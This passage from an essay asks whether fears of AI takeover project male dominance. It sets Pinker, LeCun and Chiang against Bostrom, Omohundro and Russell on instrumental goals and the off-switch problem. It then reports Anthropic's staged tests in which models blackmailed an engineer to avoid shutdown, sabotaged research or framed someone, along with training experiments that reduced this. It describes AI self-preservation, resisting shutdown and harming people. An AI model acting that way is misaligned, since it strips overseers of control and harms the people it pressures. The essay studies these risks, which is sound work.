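Motives do matter to one part of the argument. Chalmers says only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, and he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, will not want to take the next step. Governments might ban the work, for example. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to stop the work, because a foreign power might then reach superintelligence first. If he is right about the obstacles, anyone forecasting an intelligence explosion has to study what companies and governments want as well as what the machines can do.

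O'Sullivan's attack on "the manufacture of inevitability" applies here, because Good's feedback loop needs chips, electricity and permission, and people can withhold all of them. Even some of the people running the loop now talk about limiting it. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and that he was eager to work on shared measures.

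Companies could easily get around such a limit. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that companies held back on pretraining would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods. But if they agreed on limits that covered those methods too, and kept to them, there might be no explosion even if *p* were well above 1.

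## Is the fear of an AI takeover a projection of male dominance?

Companies have less reason to hold back if a far more capable machine would do as people tell it. Several well-known sceptics expect it to, and think that people who fear a takeover are attributing the ambitions of domineering men to software. Unlike the theory of womb envy, this criticism includes a claim about machines, which we can test by working out which actions would help a system achieve a goal and by observing what real systems do.

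### Alpha males, elephants and corporations

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the charge most directly in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. He attributed despots' desire to rule to certain testosterone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in humans. He found it telling that many prophets of technology never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to kill innocent people or dominate civilisation.

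In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, similarly argue that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They think we confuse being clever with wanting power because intelligence helped our ancestors gain social rank. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent, yet they live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. The males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun see no reason for AI to have a survival instinct, since it never went through natural selection.

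The elephants are good evidence against the film plot in which a computer that becomes intelligent enough naturally wants to rule. They are weaker evidence that dominance is male, since female meerkats fight for rank and the winner often kills the other females' pups. If men were projecting their own urge to dominate, we would expect them to fear AI more than women do, but surveys find the opposite. Women might fear a domineering machine because they have dealt with domineering men, but that would be learning from experience rather than projection.

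The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang attributes the fear to business rather than biology. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says every technology start-up wants to do the same: grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and become a monopoly. The imaginary AI never considers whether its plan is a good idea. Corporations don't either, he says, because the market doesn't reward their leaders for doing so. He concludes that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

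Chiang thinks the people warning about AI are probably sincere. He points out that Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained from a distraction, was fairly relaxed about AI.

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Scott Alexander replied that anyone can find resemblances of this kind. As an example, he suggested that the same reasoning could make black holes a projection, because Einstein was a superstar who helped science departments take money from the humanities. He also objected that Bostrom, in Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago, had developed the argument about AI risk before technology billionaires took it up.

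Alexander's best point is that the resemblance between companies and the feared AI may be real and still not be reassuring. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that offline friendships matter, but the company has little incentive to act on it. If a company made up of ordinary people can neglect what all of them value, a machine might do so too. Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed Chiang's purpose, which was to warn about capitalism. On that reading, Chiang's essay may be right about companies, but it gives no reason to think AI is safe.

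### Reasons to stay switched on

Theorists of AI takeover start by agreeing with Pinker that people should not project human motives onto machines. Bostrom (2012) gave the same warning in *The Superintelligent Will*, three years before Pinker did. He borrowed Yudkowsky's example of old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found such women attractive and apparently assumed that a giant insect would too.

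Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island. He called this the orthogonality thesis. Pinker's claim that intelligence doesn't supply goals is nearly the same idea, though only Pinker found it comforting.

They disagree because of instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they help with something else. Bostrom argued that a few of these help with almost any final goal: staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more capable, and acquiring better technology and more resources. A woman who plans to drive to her child's school to collect him has a reason to keep petrol in the car and to avoid getting locked in the office. Neither reason depends on her sex or on a wish to dominate anybody.

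The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made the argument earlier, using a robot that cares only about chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, he said that such a robot would resist being turned off, because it can't play chess when it is off. He said it would also break into other machines to copy itself, and would steal resources. The paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled that some people in his audiences reacted to the argument by standing up, red in the face, and screaming.

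Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it to avoid trouble. His point answers much of Zador and LeCun's argument about testosterone. A machine that can plan may act to preserve itself without an instinct for survival, though they are right that nobody needs to give it one.

Chess programs now beat every human player, and none has tried to stop anyone from closing it. They choose moves on a board and don't model the computer they run on or its power supply. Omohundro meant a more powerful system that acts in the world and can predict how its actions will affect its own future. Bostrom claimed only that many such systems are likely to pursue these goals. An agent might gain more by keeping its promises, or find that extra resources aren't worth what it takes to get them.

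### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known form in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). He called Hollywood's idea of spontaneously evil machines "just silly". His example is a robot told only to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

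A robot's calculation can favor disabling its off switch without including fear, pride or a wish for power. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and nothing else counts. There is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it can disable the switch without putting the delivery at risk, doing so raises its expected score to 1, so it does. It would do the same if the chance of interruption were one in a million.

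Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. If interfering with the switch gives people a 20% chance of stopping the robot, its expected score is 0.8, and it does better to leave the switch alone. But a more capable robot might reduce that risk to 1%, which would raise its expected score to 0.99, and it would then disable the switch. A machine may therefore behave well because it is too weak to get away with resistance, and stop behaving well as it becomes more capable.

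Russell's remedy is to make the robot uncertain about what people want. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that making coffee now would be worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance that it would cost her 10, perhaps by waking the baby. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and lets her decide whether to switch it off, she will allow the coffee only when she wants it, which is worth 6 on average, so the robot does best by leaving the choice to her. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell presents as a theorem the claim that such a robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off.

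This depends on the owner being a fairly good judge. If she makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, letting her decide is worth only 2 points, no more than going ahead without her. A robot that is already certain the coffee is a good idea gains nothing by asking, and loses something if she sometimes presses the switch by mistake. Russell acknowledges that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, so a robot that learns what they want from their behavior will need to allow for that.

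### LeCun's answer

LeCun and Russell argued about the coffee robot in a public online discussion in September 2019, after LeCun shared the article he wrote with Zador. LeCun accepted the logic but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world", a remark reproduced in the forum post *Fetch The Coffee!*. He said people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would have to be "ridiculously stupid" to give it such a goal without safeguards. He compared this to building a car without brakes, which is possible but which he saw no reason for anyone to do.

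He suggested that designers could penalise harmful behaviour in the robot's objective, add more penalties when they noticed new problems, and build a second machine whose only job was to stop the first. He also said the robot would have no reason to protect itself once the coffee had arrived.

In the numerical example, a penalty of a whole point for touching the switch works, because the robot can then never gain by touching it. But the robot could still lock the kitchen door or tell its owner that it has already stopped. Designers would have to anticipate every such trick or find a general way to express what people object to, which Russell was trying to do.

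Finishing the job may not end the danger either. Bostrom imagined an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. This happens only if the agent loses nothing it values by checking, and a small charge for electricity would eventually stop it. LeCun is probably right about simple jobs with a clear end, but companies also want machines to run businesses and do research, which have no obvious last step.

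By this stage LeCun and Russell were arguing mostly about the people who design machines. LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, after seeing the effects, and he saw this as an ordinary case of people correcting a mistake. Russell took it as proof that clever people had already given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both descriptions are fair, so the important question is whether people will always have time to correct such mistakes.

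Pinker had assumed they would, because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". That was reasonable to say in 2015, but it no longer describes AI. LeCun's 2019 remark that essentially no AI system was autonomous is also out of date, since companies now let agents carry out long tasks by themselves.

LeCun also said that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be designed as one. Russell replied with the example of fossil-fuel companies, which nobody designed to damage the climate. They were pursuing profit, and they outmanoeuvred the people who tried to stop them. Chiang had used corporations to explain why technologists imagine dangerous machines, whereas Russell used them as evidence that the danger could be real.

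*Fetch The Coffee!* offers a better defence of LeCun's position. A robot that could handle any request, not just this one, would have to work out whose coffee to fetch and how much. It would have to know that freezing the coffee to prevent spills isn't acceptable, and that a photograph of coffee won't do. It would be strange if a machine that understood all this didn't know that killing somebody on the way counts as failure. People who replied to the post objected that knowing what someone means is different from caring about it.

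When this argument took place, nobody had a machine that could understand a wide range of requests. Developers now have many, and can test how these machines behave when someone threatens to shut them down.

### Blackmail in staged tests

In 2025 Anthropic published a study that put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model handling a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. According to the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), Anthropic's figures show that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs.

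In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) followed this up with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. They used three tests that each gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it: blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

Zador and LeCun argued that an AI would not want to take over, partly because it would lack a survival instinct. That part of their argument has not held up well. Blackmailing one man is far from taking over the world, but some of these models did harm a person to avoid being shut down. They had no testosterone or evolutionary history, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had tried to give them a survival instinct.

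Researchers staged these scenes and chose the threat, the secret and the opportunity, so the 22% is a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in an ordinary office. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". That is a good reason to ask how many other scenarios the team tried, but it doesn't change what the models did in this one. The evidence also no longer comes only from staged scenes, since nobody planned the breakouts from test environments that worried Coxon.

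A more interesting objection is that the model may have been playing a part. Kutasov and colleagues think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In one scenario, about sabotaging cancer research, they varied the AI's name. It misbehaved much more often under other names than as Claude, the character that Anthropic's safety training had taught it to play. Russell's argument doesn't predict this, since a robot has the same reason to avoid being switched off whatever its name.

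The attempts to fix the problem gave some support to both LeCun and Russell. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. Developers had noticed a fault and corrected it, as LeCun said they would.

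But the correction didn't always carry over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Perfect scores from newer models are also harder to interpret, because the internet text they were trained on may have described the blackmail test.

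### Stories about AI as training data

Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned how an AI behaves from science fiction, where machines have been revolting for about a century. To test this, they had a model write new stories about AIs that behave well, then trained a model on them before its ordinary training in conversation. The stories were clearly fictional and not about blackmail, but they significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. A larger collection cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, but it also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, so the drop can't be attributed to the stories alone.

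In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect of such texts more directly by training small language models from scratch. One model learned from ordinary internet text. For another, they filtered out most writing about AI, including fictional villains such as HAL. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving either badly or well. The invented documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

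They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of situations. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Some situations resembled those in the invented documents, while others came from textbooks that the researchers had not used to write the documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

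| Training text | Questions like the documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI examples added | 9% | 6% |

The model given extra bad examples chose the bad action about half the time, as it would have by guessing. It was no worse than the ordinary model on the textbook questions. After all the models received the same further training in how to behave as assistants, it did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The good examples had a much larger effect, which persisted after the later training.

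The filtered model's results suggest that what people already write about AI does some harm, but they don't show which writing is responsible, because the filter removed general discussion of AI along with portrayals of villainous AI. Tice and colleagues count both fiction and technical papers on how AI could deceive people among the writing that might teach models to misbehave. Bostrom and Russell may have contributed a little to the behaviour they warned about, but adding bad examples did too little damage in this experiment to justify keeping quiet about the risks.

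These results also complicate Pinker's and Chiang's critiques. Even if people did project their own ambition, or their employer's, onto imaginary machines, their fear becomes partly accurate if a real machine learns from those stories how an AI behaves. Developers would have to train Pinker's gentler AI, perhaps on stories about machines that let people switch them off, because it would not develop "naturally", as he put it. Neither experiment compared domineering machines that behave like men with any other kind, so nobody yet knows whether the "alpha male" part of the critique matters.

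If a model blackmails an engineer because AIs do that in films, that also weakens the takeover argument, because the model's behaviour is then poor evidence that any capable agent would work out the same plan for itself. But the filtered model still chose the bad action in 22% to 31% of cases. It might have been guessing, copying ambitious humans in the rest of its training data, or picking the action that would best serve a goal.

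Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by taking a model trained on almost no text about AI and rewarding it for finishing long tasks that people sometimes interrupt. If it learned to prevent the interruptions, Russell's argument would explain the behaviour without the influence of stories like *The Terminator*. If only models trained on such stories learned to do it, developers would have good reason to choose training text more carefully.
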